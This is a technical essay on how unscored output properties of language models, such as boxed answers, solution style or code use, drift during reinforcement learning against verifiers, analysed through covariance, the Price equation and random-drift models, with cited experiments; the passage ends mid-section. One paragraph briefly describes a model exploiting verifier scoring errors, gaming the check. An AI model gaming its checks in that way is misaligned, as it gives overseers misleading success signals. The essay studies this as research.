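# Why Properties a Verifier Never Scores Drift During Training

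## What a verifier scores, what it leaves out, and how training moves both

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The program, or verifier, might run unit tests on a piece of code or compare a solution's final answer with a known one. Its score, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, is the reward, and training makes outputs that pass more likely.

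Such a verdict covers a small part of what a model writes. A solution to a mathematics problem also has a length, a layout, a language and a level of expressed confidence, and a program that compares answers checks none of these. They are unscored properties, meaning measurable features of a model's outputs or behaviour that do not directly affect the verdict. They often change during training, sometimes drastically, while the reward keeps rising.

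The box around a final answer is a small, well-measured example. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six small Qwen and Llama models on competition mathematics, in 1,668 runs designed to compare ways of allocating compute. Solutions to such problems usually put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around it. The study's default verifier read the last number in the final box, or the last number in the text if there was no box. A correct answer could therefore be rewarded with or without the box, and in some runs the models gradually stopped using it.

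To measure this drift, the researchers also scored each model with a strict verifier that accepts only boxed answers. They counted an evaluation as drifted when accuracy under the default verifier exceeded accuracy under the strict one by more than 0.1. One run of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ended with an accuracy of 0.814 under the default verifier and 0.004 under the strict one, so the model still got about four in five answers right but almost never boxed a correct answer.

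In most runs, the model kept boxing its answers. The losses came mainly in long or fast training, and even then only in some runs. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in the same standard configuration with three sets of random seeds. Drift was present at the end of 0 of 12 runs in the first set, 2 of 24 in the second, and 0 of 24 in the third. In the three settings below, drift was comparatively common, and the researchers also trained with the strict verifier as the reward. The counts are drifted evaluations in runs of the standard algorithm.

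| Model and training | Default verifier as reward | Strict verifier as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, hardest problems | 16 of 204 | 0 of 204 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, twice the token budget | 33 of 396 | 0 of 792 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, twice the learning rate | 49 of 408 | 0 of 408 |

Including 792 evaluations of runs that also selected their training prompts, the strict controls total 2,196 evaluations, and none showed drift. The strict verifier did not reduce accuracy either. On Qwen3-4B, accuracy as scored by the default verifier changed by +0.008 (interval −0.019 to +0.036).

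Some early configurations also rewarded brevity, giving shorter correct solutions to a problem more credit than longer correct ones. Under this length reward, two of three Qwen3-4B runs stopped boxing their answers, and their strict-verifier accuracies fell to 0.165 and 0.077 while default accuracy stayed high. A box takes a few tokens, so dropping it may have increased the reward, though the study does not isolate that effect. In the other runs the reward had no length term, and it's less obvious why boxing changed at all.

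### From verdicts to updates

The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. At each training step, it generates several complete outputs, or rollouts, for each of several prompts. Singh and colleagues used eight prompts with eight rollouts each. The verifier then assigns rollout $i$ a reward $R_i$.

Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The result is the rollout's advantage:

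$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\operatorname{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\operatorname{std}(R)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If six of eight rollouts pass, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. The update changes the model's parameters to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

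When all eight rollouts in a group pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the group's mean, so all eight advantages are zero and the group produces no update. This happened in half of the groups in the standard Qwen3-0.6B runs, where 36% were all wrong and 14% were all correct.

A group whose solutions all receive the same score also can't correct drift in an unscored property. Suppose all eight solutions to a problem are correct, but three lack a box. The default verifier passes all eight, so the group doesn't push the model towards or away from boxing. The strict verifier fails the three unboxed solutions, so the update favours the boxed ones and begins correcting the model when boxes start to go missing.

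Standard GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a solution passes, the update therefore makes its algebra more likely, along with its wording, its length and its formatting, such as a boxed or unboxed answer.

### Ignoring a property and scoring it badly

A verifier can also incorrectly score something it does check. An answer matcher may reject a correct fraction because the reference answer is a decimal, or a weak unit test may accept a program that fails on other inputs. These scoring errors reward the wrong thing, and a model that learns to exploit them is gaming the check, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

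Changing one property of an output, keeping everything else fixed, and rerunning the verifier can distinguish a scoring error from an unscored property. If the verdict flips when it shouldn't, the verifier scores the property with an error, and if the verdict stays the same, the property is unscored. Removing the box from a correct solution usually leaves the default verdict at 1, so boxing is unscored. However, if the solution mentions another number after its answer, the default verifier reads that number once the box is gone, and the verdict flips. The edit has to be small because a verdict can depend on a property indirectly. For example, forcing a model to reason in half the space may well change its answer, even though the verifier doesn't count words.

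Training can change a property that the verifier doesn't score. If the verdict is the same with and without the box, the reward favours neither, yet the frequency of boxing can still change. A few lines of algebra show how.

### The covariance equation

For a fixed prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy produces output $y$, and let $h(y)$ measure some property of $y$, for instance 1 if the answer is boxed and 0 if not. The property's level $H$ is the average of $h$ over the policy's outputs, $H = \sum_y \pi(y)\,h(y)$.

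Now suppose that a training step multiplies the probability of each output by $1 + \eta A(y)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The advantages average zero over the policy, so the new probabilities still sum to one. The change in the level of the property is

$$\Delta H = \sum_y \pi(y)\bigl(1+\eta A(y)\bigr)h(y) - \sum_y \pi(y)\,h(y) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[A h] = \eta\operatorname{Cov}(A, h).$$

The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Since the mean of $A$ is zero, the covariance here equals the mean of the product. It is nonzero whenever outputs with the property have, on average, higher or lower advantages than outputs without it, even if the reward does not depend on $h$.

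With a pass-or-fail reward the covariance takes a form that is easy to read. If a fraction $p$ of rollouts pass, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(R, h) = p(1-p)\bigl(\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{pass}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{fail}]\bigr).$$

Suppose half the rollouts pass, and $h$ appears in 60% of passes and 50% of failures. The covariance of $h$ with the reward is $0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.025$. GRPO divides the centered reward by its standard deviation, here 0.5, so passes have an advantage of +1 and failures −1, and the covariance of $h$ with the advantage is 0.05. With $\eta = 0.01$, the step moves $h$ from 55% of outputs to 55.05%. Direct calculation gives the same result, since passes now make up 50.5% of outputs and failures 49.5%, and $0.505 \times 0.6 + 0.495 \times 0.5 = 0.5505$.

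A twentieth of a percentage point is small, but a run has hundreds of steps, and the total change depends on how the covariance changes over the run. If training only moved probability from failures to passes, the factor $p(1-p)$ would shrink towards zero as the pass rate rose, and $h$ would level off at 60%, its share among passes. In this idealized picture, a property ends up exactly as common as it already was among the passing outputs.

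Because of that limit, shifting probability from wrong solutions to right ones cannot explain why the Qwen3-4B run that finished at 0.004 lost its boxes. The run stopped boxing only late in training, so its correct solutions must have had boxes before then. The mix within the correct solutions must therefore have changed, even though they all receive the same reward. Possible causes are chance in which solutions the model sampled and the ways a real update differs from clean reweighting.

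GRPO's advantages average zero within each prompt's group, so the covariance to measure is the one among rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose a model boxes its answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones. Boxing then correlates with passing across the whole batch. But if boxed and unboxed solutions to each problem pass equally often, GRPO's comparison makes boxing neither more nor less likely.

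### The Price equation

Biologists have had this equation for half a century. In 1970 George Price published an identity for the change in the average of a trait from one generation to the next. *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) gives it in the form

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{1}{\bar w}\operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z],$$

where $z$ is the trait, $w$ is fitness (roughly, number of descendants) and $\bar w$ is average fitness. The covariance is the selection term: a trait becomes more common if its bearers leave more descendants, whether or not the trait is the cause. The expectation is the transmission term, which covers the case where offspring differ from their parents.

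Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same identity for language models. Outputs replace organisms, and the ratio $\omega(y) = \pi_{t+1}(y)/\pi_t(y)$, the factor by which a training step multiplies an output's probability, replaces fitness. For any property of the text itself, the transmission term is zero, because a given text has a box or lacks one no matter which version of the model produced it. This leaves $\Delta H = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, h)$, which is exact for any step size and any training algorithm. The transmission term returns for properties inside the model, such as the strength of an activation along some direction, because an update can change their value for the same text.

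The covariance equation above approximates this identity by substituting $1 + \eta A$ for $\omega$. Soubki and colleagues tested the identity itself by tracking 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model over 20 GRPO updates, with the lower layers frozen so that the transmission term vanished. Their covariance estimates matched the measured changes with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. This supports their estimation procedure, but it is weaker evidence for a theory of drift, because an identity has to hold and $\omega$ can only be computed once the updated model exists. They describe the equation as accounting rather than forecasting. In the same experiment, the features that initially correlated with reward moved for three to five steps and then levelled off while accuracy on the training problems kept improving, so a covariance measured at the start of training is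 a poor guide to drift near the end.

If $h$ is the reward itself and the advantage is reward minus its mean, the equation gives a rise in expected reward of $\eta$ times the variance of the reward. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the biological counterpart, Fisher's fundamental theorem, from the Price equation in the same way. Without variance in the reward there is no selection, as in the uniform group. The property must also vary for selection to act on it. If every rollout has a box, boxing has zero covariance with any reward, and no step of this kind can change it until some rollouts appear without a box.

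### The same change in parameter space

Training doesn't adjust the probabilities of outputs one by one. It adjusts shared parameters $\theta$, and each parameter affects a great many outputs. If the update is a plain gradient step on expected reward $J$, the first-order change in a property is

$$\Delta H \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta H \cdot \nabla_\theta J, \qquad \nabla_\theta H = \mathbb{E}[h\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta], \quad \nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta].$$

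Training changes the property if the direction in parameter space that raises reward has a component along the direction that raises the property. Two vectors in a large space are seldom exactly perpendicular, so some change is normal. The formula also applies to prompts not used in training. If $H$ is taken over casual conversation and $J$ over mathematics problems, the inner product may still be far from zero because the model uses the same parameters for both.

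The inner product turns into the covariance under a particular kind of update, the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the output distribution changes instead of how far the parameters travel. The match is exact if the parameters are flexible enough to raise or lower each output's probability separately. Researchers have worked this out most fully for one property, the policy's entropy, or the spread of its probability over different outputs. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives, to first order,

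$$\Delta \mathcal H \approx -\eta\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),\, A(x, y)\bigr),$$

so that entropy falls when the outputs that earn reward are the ones the model already favoured. This is the covariance equation with $h = -\log \pi$. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) reaches the covariance by way of the parameter-space inner product, and needs an explicit assumption about projections to get from one to the other.

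Practical training departs from the natural gradient, and the departures are not all small. For a policy with a separate adjustable score for each output, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that a plain policy-gradient step changes an output's score by $\eta\,\pi(y)A(y)$, which includes an additional factor of the output's own probability. The property's drift then depends on the covariance of $h$ with $\pi A$. Suppose half the probability on a prompt lies on passes, and half the passes and half the failures have the property, so the ordinary covariance is zero. If the passes with the property are all one stock solution of probability 0.25, while the remaining probability is spread thinly over many texts, that stock solution gains far more than any other pass, and the property becomes more common. The update rule causes this increase,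 since the reward contains no information about $h$. Other parts of the algorithm can have similar effects. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that clipping, which limits how far one step may move a probability, can by itself raise or lower entropy.

The version of the covariance equation with advantages predicts step-by-step entropy changes in real runs rather badly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the covariance terms with the measured entropy changes over several training runs and reports rank correlations that are generally small. The paper suggests that this is because the derivations assume plain gradient descent, while the training used a different optimizer. This is plausible because Adam, the optimizer in the boxed-answer runs, rescales each parameter's step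 by the recent size of its gradients, and the result need not point along $\nabla_\theta J$. The covariance equation is therefore unreliable for predicting the size of a single step, but it is useful for telling apart the reasons why a property might move.

### What finite samples add

So far the advantages have been averages over everything the policy might produce. A real step sees a few dozen rollouts, and the update follows the covariance within that sample. For a batch of $N$ rollouts the equation becomes, roughly,

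$$\Delta H \approx \eta\operatorname{Cov}(A, h) + \eta\,\xi, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 0, \quad \operatorname{sd}(\xi) \approx \frac{\sigma_A\,\sigma_h}{\sqrt N},$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_h$ are the standard deviations of the advantage and the property. The noise $\xi$ arises because, in any finite batch, the passing rollouts will happen to contain a little more or a little less of the property than their long-run share.

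In the worked example, the covariance with reward was 0.025. With 64 rollouts from prompts like that one, the standard deviation of the noise is about $0.5 \times 0.5 / 8 \approx 0.031$, which is larger than the signal, so around one step in five would move the property in the opposite direction from the covariance. If the covariance held steady over many steps, the signal would outgrow the noise, because independent random contributions partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Over 100 steps, the covariance would contribute $2.5\eta$ and the noise about $0.31\eta$.

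The square-root formula may be optimistic. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) tracks the covariance between log-probability and advantage token by token over 50 GRPO steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and reports that a small fraction of tokens dominates the total. A sum dominated by a few extreme values varies more from batch to batch than a rule of thumb based on typical values would suggest.

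### Zero, incidental and causal covariance

When the covariance is zero, only the noise remains. A property that doesn't affect passing, and isn't correlated with any feature that does, still undergoes random drift, moving a little at every step in a direction set by chance. The equation has no term for where the property started, so nothing brings it back. The patchy results on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the same configuration lost its boxes in two of 60 runs, look more like chance than a steady push, though a weak push that rarely gets going would look much the same.

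A property can also covary with reward without affecting it. Careful solutions, for example, may be both correct and boxed more often, so boxing correlates with correctness even though the box doesn't affect the verdict. Soubki and colleagues built this situation in a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. A hidden quality score determined each action's chance of reward. They gave the actions a label that correlated with quality but never entered the reward, then ran 2,000 GRPO updates. The label hitchhiked on quality, becoming more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

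In the remaining case the covariance is causal, because the property itself changes the chance of passing or the size of the reward. A property that helps, like checking one's arithmetic, will spread, which is usually what the developer wanted. The worrying case is a property that someone values but that lowers the reward, because training will push against it for as long as any of it is left. The length reward may have done this to boxes by reducing the reward for the extra tokens they take up. The strict verifier instead favored boxes by making them a condition of passing, which turned boxing into a scored property.

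The size of the covariance doesn't indicate whether it is incidental or causal, and a value of 0.025 has the same effect on the next step either way. One way to distinguish the two is to add the property to some outputs, remove it from others, and measure the change in reward. They may also behave differently over time. An incidental correlation may disappear once training has changed the mix of outputs, but if the property directly lowers the reward, that effect persists until someone changes the reward or the model finds a way to avoid it.

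### Two meanings of "drift"

The word "drift" has opposite meanings in two of the fields that this subject borrows from. In genetics, drift is undirected change. The frequency of a gene wanders because each generation is a finite sample of the one before, and geneticists contrast drift with selection. In stochastic calculus, the mathematics of randomly moving quantities, drift is the directed part of the motion. A standard equation there is

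$$dX = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

in which $\mu$ is the drift, and $\sigma$ scales the random jitter $dW$, whose name is diffusion. Applied to the equation for $\Delta H$, the two vocabularies collide: $\eta\operatorname{Cov}(A,h)$ is selection to a geneticist and drift to a probabilist, and $\eta\,\xi$ is drift to the geneticist and diffusion to the probabilist.

Papers on language models mostly use "drift" loosely, for a model that has moved away from where it was. Singh and colleagues define it precisely, but only for their own setup, as a gap of more than 0.1 between their two verifiers. Here "drift" alone means any lasting change in an unscored property during training, whatever the cause. "Random drift" has the meaning it has in genetics, change that comes from sampling noise and has no preferred direction.

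## Random drift when nothing pulls a property back

Even when boxing has zero covariance with advantage over everything the policy might write, the two are often correlated by chance within a batch. Suppose four of eight solutions to a problem are correct, and four of the eight, chosen at random, have boxes. The boxes are split evenly between correct and incorrect solutions in only 36 of the 70 possible arrangements. In the other 34, the update makes boxing slightly more likely if it is more common among the correct solutions, and slightly less likely if it is more common among the incorrect ones.

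These accidental pushes average zero, but each step begins from the policy that the previous one produced. Over $T$ steps the variances of the pushes add up, so the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of $T$:

$$\operatorname{sd}(H_T - H_0) \approx \eta\,\sigma_A\,\sigma_h\sqrt{T/N}.$$

If someone trains many copies of a model from the same start with different random seeds, the average boxing rate stays the same, but the rates of individual copies spread apart. With $\eta = 0.01$, 64 rollouts a step, half of them passing, and a property that half of the outputs have, one step changes the property's rate with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. The spread is about 0.6 points after 100 steps and about 6 after 10,000. In a single run, this random drift is easy to mistake for a trend.

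The spread grows with the square root of the number of steps only if nothing pulls the property back. If training removed 1% of any departure from the starting value at every step, the spread would settle at about seven times the noise of one step. Without that pull, it reaches a hundred times the noise of one step after 10,000 steps and keeps growing.

### Two equally correct styles

Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright developed the standard model of this process in population genetics between 1922 and 1931. In the Wright-Fisher model, each generation is a random sample of the one before. A simple self-training loop works the same way. A model writes solutions, a verifier discards the wrong ones, and the developer refits the model to 100 solutions that passed. The refitted model then writes the next round.

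Say that 70% of the correct solutions set out their working in numbered steps and 30% in continuous prose, and that both styles pass equally often. Each of the 100 kept solutions then has numbered steps with probability 0.7. If the refitted model reproduces the shares in its training set, the expected share $p$ of numbered steps after one round is still 0.7, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046,$$

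or 4.6 percentage points. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that a simple language model, one that draws its words independently, follows the Wright-Fisher model exactly when it is repeatedly fitted to its own samples. His version also covers loops that retain old data. If the 100 fresh solutions make up only a tenth of the training set, the standard deviation of one round falls to a tenth, or 0.46 points.

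The expected share doesn't change, but the expected variety does. After one round,

$$\mathbb{E}[p'(1-p')] = p - \Bigl(p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{M}\Bigr) = \Bigl(1-\frac{1}{M}\Bigr)\,p(1-p).$$

With 100 solutions, $p(1-p)$ loses 1% of its value per round on average and halves in about 69 rounds. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, simulated this kind of inheritance between models and matched the predicted decay to within 0.5%. So diversity falls on average even though neither style has an advantage. A researcher who tracked only diversity would see a systematic decline that the reward did not cause.

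The table shows the two styles over many rounds. The third column shows what the spread would be if it kept growing with the square root of the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Spread across runs (points) | Square-root rule (points) | Expected $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 14.5 | 0.190 |
| 69 | 32.4 | 38.1 | 0.105 |
| 200 | 42.6 | 64.8 | 0.028 |

The spread grows more slowly than the rule predicts because a share can't go below zero or above 100%. Every run eventually reaches one of those limits, after about 122 rounds on average. When all runs have done so, the average share of numbered steps is still 70%, so numbered steps must have taken over in 70% of runs and prose in the other 30%. More generally, the probability that a neutral style takes over equals its current share.

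The limits are absorbing states, so a run that enters one never leaves. If none of the 100 kept solutions is in prose, the refitted model assigns prose a probability of zero and can't produce examples from which a later model could relearn it. The chance of missing a style in one round is negligible when its share is 30% ($0.7^{100}$), but rises to 37% once its share has drifted down to 1% ($0.99^{100}$).

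Real networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so their absorbing states are not perfectly absorbing, and a lost style can return. But this can take a long time. If the style retains a probability of one in a million and the loop keeps 100 solutions a round, it takes about 10,000 rounds on average to reappear. It then makes up 1% of the kept solutions, so it has only a 1% chance of taking over.

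Gilestro also measured how trained networks depart from the exact model. Two small sequence generators lost diversity more slowly than the model predicts because they spread some probability onto items they had never seen. An image generator lost diversity faster than predicted because it concentrated on its most common outputs. When trained repeatedly on its own images of handwritten digits, it went from thirty distinct modes to one within fifteen generations. Sampling noise accounts for part of these losses, and the way each network learns speeds them up or slows them down. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) interprets earlier reports of shrinking diversity in self-trained language models as fixation by random drift. Neutral drift does predict shrinking diversity, but a learner that favours its most common outputs would also produce it.

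### How small an advantage chance can override

Exact neutrality must be rare, since almost any two styles will differ slightly in how often they pass. In 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura derived how a small advantage changes the odds of a takeover. If a style with share $p$ leaves $1+s$ copies for every copy its rival leaves, it takes over with probability

$$u(p) = \frac{1-e^{-2Nsp}}{1-e^{-2Ns}},$$

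where $N$ is the number of individuals, in this case the 100 kept solutions. Suppose numbered solutions pass 80.5% of the time and prose solutions 80%. Then $s$ is about 0.006 and the probability that numbered steps take over rises from 0.70 to 0.82, so the slightly worse style still wins in almost one run in five. If numbered solutions pass 85% of the time, prose has almost no chance. As a rule of thumb, chance dominates when $s$ is smaller than $1/N$.

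The $N$ in these formulas is the number of independent draws, which may be well below the number of solutions. If the loop draws many solutions from a few problems, and solutions to the same problem tend to share a style, 100 solutions may vary as much from round to round as 30 independent ones would. Geneticists call the smaller number the effective population size, a concept that also goes back to Wright.

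GRPO takes small steps instead of refitting the model each round, so random drift happens much more slowly. A step of size $\eta$ on $N$ rollouts changes a share with about the same variance as a refit to $N/\eta^2$ solutions. With 64 rollouts and $\eta = 0.01$, that is 640,000 solutions, and expected diversity takes about 440,000 steps to halve. With $\eta = 0.1$, it takes about 4,400.

Sampling noise alone is therefore a poor explanation for the Qwen3-4B run that ended with almost no boxed answers. A habit found in 3% of outputs eventually takes over by chance in 3% of runs, but such a takeover lasts about $2N$ rounds on average, or $2N/\eta^2$ steps under GRPO. To complete it in 500 steps with 64 rollouts, $\eta$ would have to be about 0.5, large enough to raise or lower a typical output's probability by half in one step.

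Either the real updates were much larger and noisier than in this idealized picture, or something gave the change a direction. Larger updates are conceivable because Adam rescales gradients, so a parameter whose gradient is pure noise still moves at a sizeable fraction of the full learning rate. The change could also start by chance and then be completed by something else, which would fit the finding that the same configuration lost its boxes with some seeds but not others.

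### Weights that move while performance stays the same

In his neutral theory of molecular evolution, Kimura proposed in 1968 that most genetic changes that spread through a species do so by chance. The theory doesn't extend to visible traits, because many changes in a gene don't affect the organism. Similarly, many changes to a neural network's weights don't affect its behaviour.

The smallest example is a network with two weights, $w$ and $u$, that turns an input $x$ into an output $wux$. To copy its input, the network needs $wu = 1$. The weights $w = u = 1$ achieve this, and so do $w = 2$ and $u = 0.5$. The best solutions form a curve. Large networks usually have more parameters than the training data can determine, so their best solutions can form a surface with many dimensions.

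Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the direction of improvement from a small random sample of the data, so each step contains noise. When noise pushes the weights off the surface where the loss is flat, the loss rises and the gradient pushes them back. The gradient does not correct noise that moves the weights along the surface. Repeatedly retraining a model on its own output has a similar effect. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes this retraining as a random walk of the parameters, in which the sample size sets the step length and the distance from the true parameters grows with the number of rounds.

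Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, analysed this movement in a network simple enough to treat exactly. They wanted to know whether noise in learning could cause representational drift, the neuroscience term for a change seen in recordings from the piriform cortex, a brain region that processes smells. The neural response to an odour there changes over days, although the odour remains identifiable.

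Their network had two linear layers and learned to copy its input through a wider hidden layer. It trained on one random example at a time, with a penalty on large weights, and continued long after it had learned the task. The penalty prevents the network from increasing $w$ while decreasing $u$, but the pattern of activity in the hidden layer can still rotate. If the output weights rotate with it, the output doesn't change.

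They split the movement of the weights into a part perpendicular to the minimum-loss surface and a part along it. The perpendicular part fluctuates within fixed bounds, like the property with a 1% pull. The part along the surface is a random walk. To check this, they started more than 10,000 copies of the network from the same point and trained each on different random examples. They estimated the rate of the walk from how fast the mean squared angle between earlier and later hidden representations grew, and the estimate closely matched the theory.

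The walk can be extremely slow. Noise has to push the weights off the surface before it can move them along it, so the drift rate depends on the cube of the learning rate. By their formula, a network with ten inputs, a learning rate of 0.005 and a weight penalty of 0.04 takes more than two billion steps to reach a typical rotation of six degrees.

Performance stayed the same throughout, so this is evidence of drift in weights and internal representations, but not in behaviour. Training against a verifier leaves more room for behaviour to drift, because a pass-or-fail reward depends only on whether the output passes, whereas the copying task specifies the whole output for every input. If a model can gradually stop boxing its answers without changing its pass rate, the reward is flat along that change, and noise could move the model in that direction. Results from a linear copying network can't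 show how fast this would happen.

The noise that drives such a walk can come from inputs the network has learned to ignore. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) analyses four networks in which each input has a part that matters for the task and a part that the trained network suppresses. The suppressed part has no effect on the ideal output, but it still enters the updates. In the simplest of these networks, an update at the solution is proportional to the product of the two parts, so any example that contains both nudges the weights.

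For that network, the rate at which the representations of relevant inputs drift is approximately

$$D \approx \frac{\eta^3\lambda^2}{8}(m-1)(n-m),$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the irrelevant part along each of its dimensions, $n$ is the number of input dimensions and $m$ the number that the network represents. Doubling the variance of what the network ignores makes the drift four times as fast.

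Pashakhanloo tested this on images of handwritten digits, reduced to 20 dimensions, by varying how many dimensions three of the networks could represent. A network that represents more dimensions has more ways to rotate but fewer irrelevant inputs to supply the noise. As the number of dimensions increased, the drift rate first rose and then fell, reaching zero when the network represented all 20. In a small nonlinear network, noisier irrelevant inputs also made the hidden representations change faster. The output again stayed stable, so the study shows that information irrelevant to the task can disturb the weights, but not that the disturbance affects behaviour.

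### When the movement has a direction

In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) trained a network with 83 parameters to classify iris flowers by species. Copies whose starting weights differed by at most $10^{-8}$ moved apart during training, even though their losses fell along the same curve. One possible explanation was neutral drift, meaning that many weights hardly mattered and were free to wander. Setting individual weights to zero after training gave this some support, since the loss barely changed for many of them, but the researchers found the explanation unlikely.

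A weight that moves at random should travel a long way but end up near where it began. In a random walk of 4,000 equal steps, the typical distance from the start is only about 63 steps. Danovski and colleagues compared each weight's total distance travelled with its net displacement. The two rose together roughly linearly, and no weight combined a long path with a small displacement. The researchers think it more likely that the loss was still driving the movement. Cross-entropy, the loss they used, keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in answers that are already correct, so the weights keep growing.

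This is good evidence against random drift in that network, but the experiment excluded the usual cause of such drift, sampling noise, because Danovski and colleagues computed every gradient from the full training set. They also examined weights one at a time, whereas moving in a flat direction often means changing several weights together, as when $w$ rises and $u$ falls. Still, the result shows that weights can keep moving for a reason other than chance while performance stays nearly constant, and the same could be true of an unscored property.

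*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) raises a more fundamental objection by showing that noise itself can move weights systematically. Its main example is label noise, which adds a random error of $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ to the correct answer at each training step. Although these errors average zero, the weights move steadily along the zero-loss surface towards its flatter regions, where a small change in the weights raises the loss less.

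The two-weight network makes the mechanism visible. With an input of 1, let $e$ be the difference between the output $wu$ and the noisy label. One step of SGD replaces $w$ with $w - \eta e u$ and $u$ with $u - \eta e w$. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

$$w'^2 - u'^2 = (1 - \eta^2 e^2)(w^2 - u^2).$$

The error appears only as a square, so errors of either sign bring the two weights closer to equal size. The valley around the curve $wu = 1$ has steepness $w^2 + u^2$, which is 4.25 at $w = 2$, $u = 0.5$ and falls to its minimum of 2 when the weights are equal. Without noise, $e$ is zero on the curve and the weights don't move. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 1$, the imbalance $w^2 - u^2$ halves in about 6,900 steps.

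Researchers call this effect implicit regularization, because the noise acts like a penalty that nobody added to the loss. It can occur alongside the random walk, as Li and colleagues find when the noise has the same strength in every direction and produces both random motion along the surface and a systematic push. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov say their own network only drifted randomly because it had reached a final stage of learning in which the shape of the loss around it no longer changed. Rotating the hidden layer gives equally steep solutions, so there is no flatter region for the noise to push the network towards.

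Li and colleagues also give the clearest case of movement along a zero-loss surface affecting behaviour. They study a regression task with $d$ input variables, only $k$ of which affect the answer, and a model with enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly with very different rules. Label noise moves the model towards the sparse rule that generated the data. This requires a number of examples proportional to $k \ln d$, which for ten relevant variables out of 10,000 is about 92 times a constant. Ordinary gradient descent, started from very large weights, needs a number proportional to $d$. Rules that agree on every training example give different answers on new inputs, so the noise changes the model's behaviour on those inputs even though the training loss stays at zero.

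The closest counterpart to label noise in language-model training may be a verifier that sometimes gives the wrong verdict at random. The theorem doesn't cover this case. It describes plain SGD in the limit of very small learning rates, over a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$, and Li and colleagues leave Adam to future work.

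## Drift whose direction comes from the training algorithm

Assigning rewards by coin flip is the cleanest test of undirected drift because, unlike a verifier that sometimes errs at random, a coin flip carries no information about which answers are right. Every rollout has the same chance of a reward whatever it contains, so the advantage has zero covariance with every property of the output, which leaves only random drift. If a property nevertheless moves in the same direction in run after run, that direction must come from the update rule.

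### Training on coin flips

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps and gave each rollout a reward of 1 with probability one half. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised accuracy by 29.1 points.

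A habit that none of the rewards scored also became more common. Shao and colleagues call it code reasoning, and count any answer that contains the word "python". Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output itself. Under random rewards, this share rose to as much as 95.6%.

One run can't show that such a rise has a direction, because a neutral habit found in 65% of outputs eventually takes over by chance in 65% of runs. Shao and colleagues also trained with reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points at every setting, even though only about one group in 60 contained any reward at 0.001. At a probability of zero, nothing changed, because every advantage was zero. If accuracy simply followed the habit, it would rise in all four runs by chance about 18% of the time.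 The speed of the rise is better evidence of a direction, since a neutral takeover under GRPO should take far more than a few hundred steps unless the updates are very large.

Random rewards did not produce the same gain in other model families. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and several of them never wrote code. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98.0% of its answers, but only 21.0% of those answers were correct, compared with 40.0% of its answers without code. An algorithm that makes common behaviors more common would not help models that never write code, and it would keep OLMo2-7B-SFT writing code even though its answers are less accurate when it does.

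### How clipping could favour common habits

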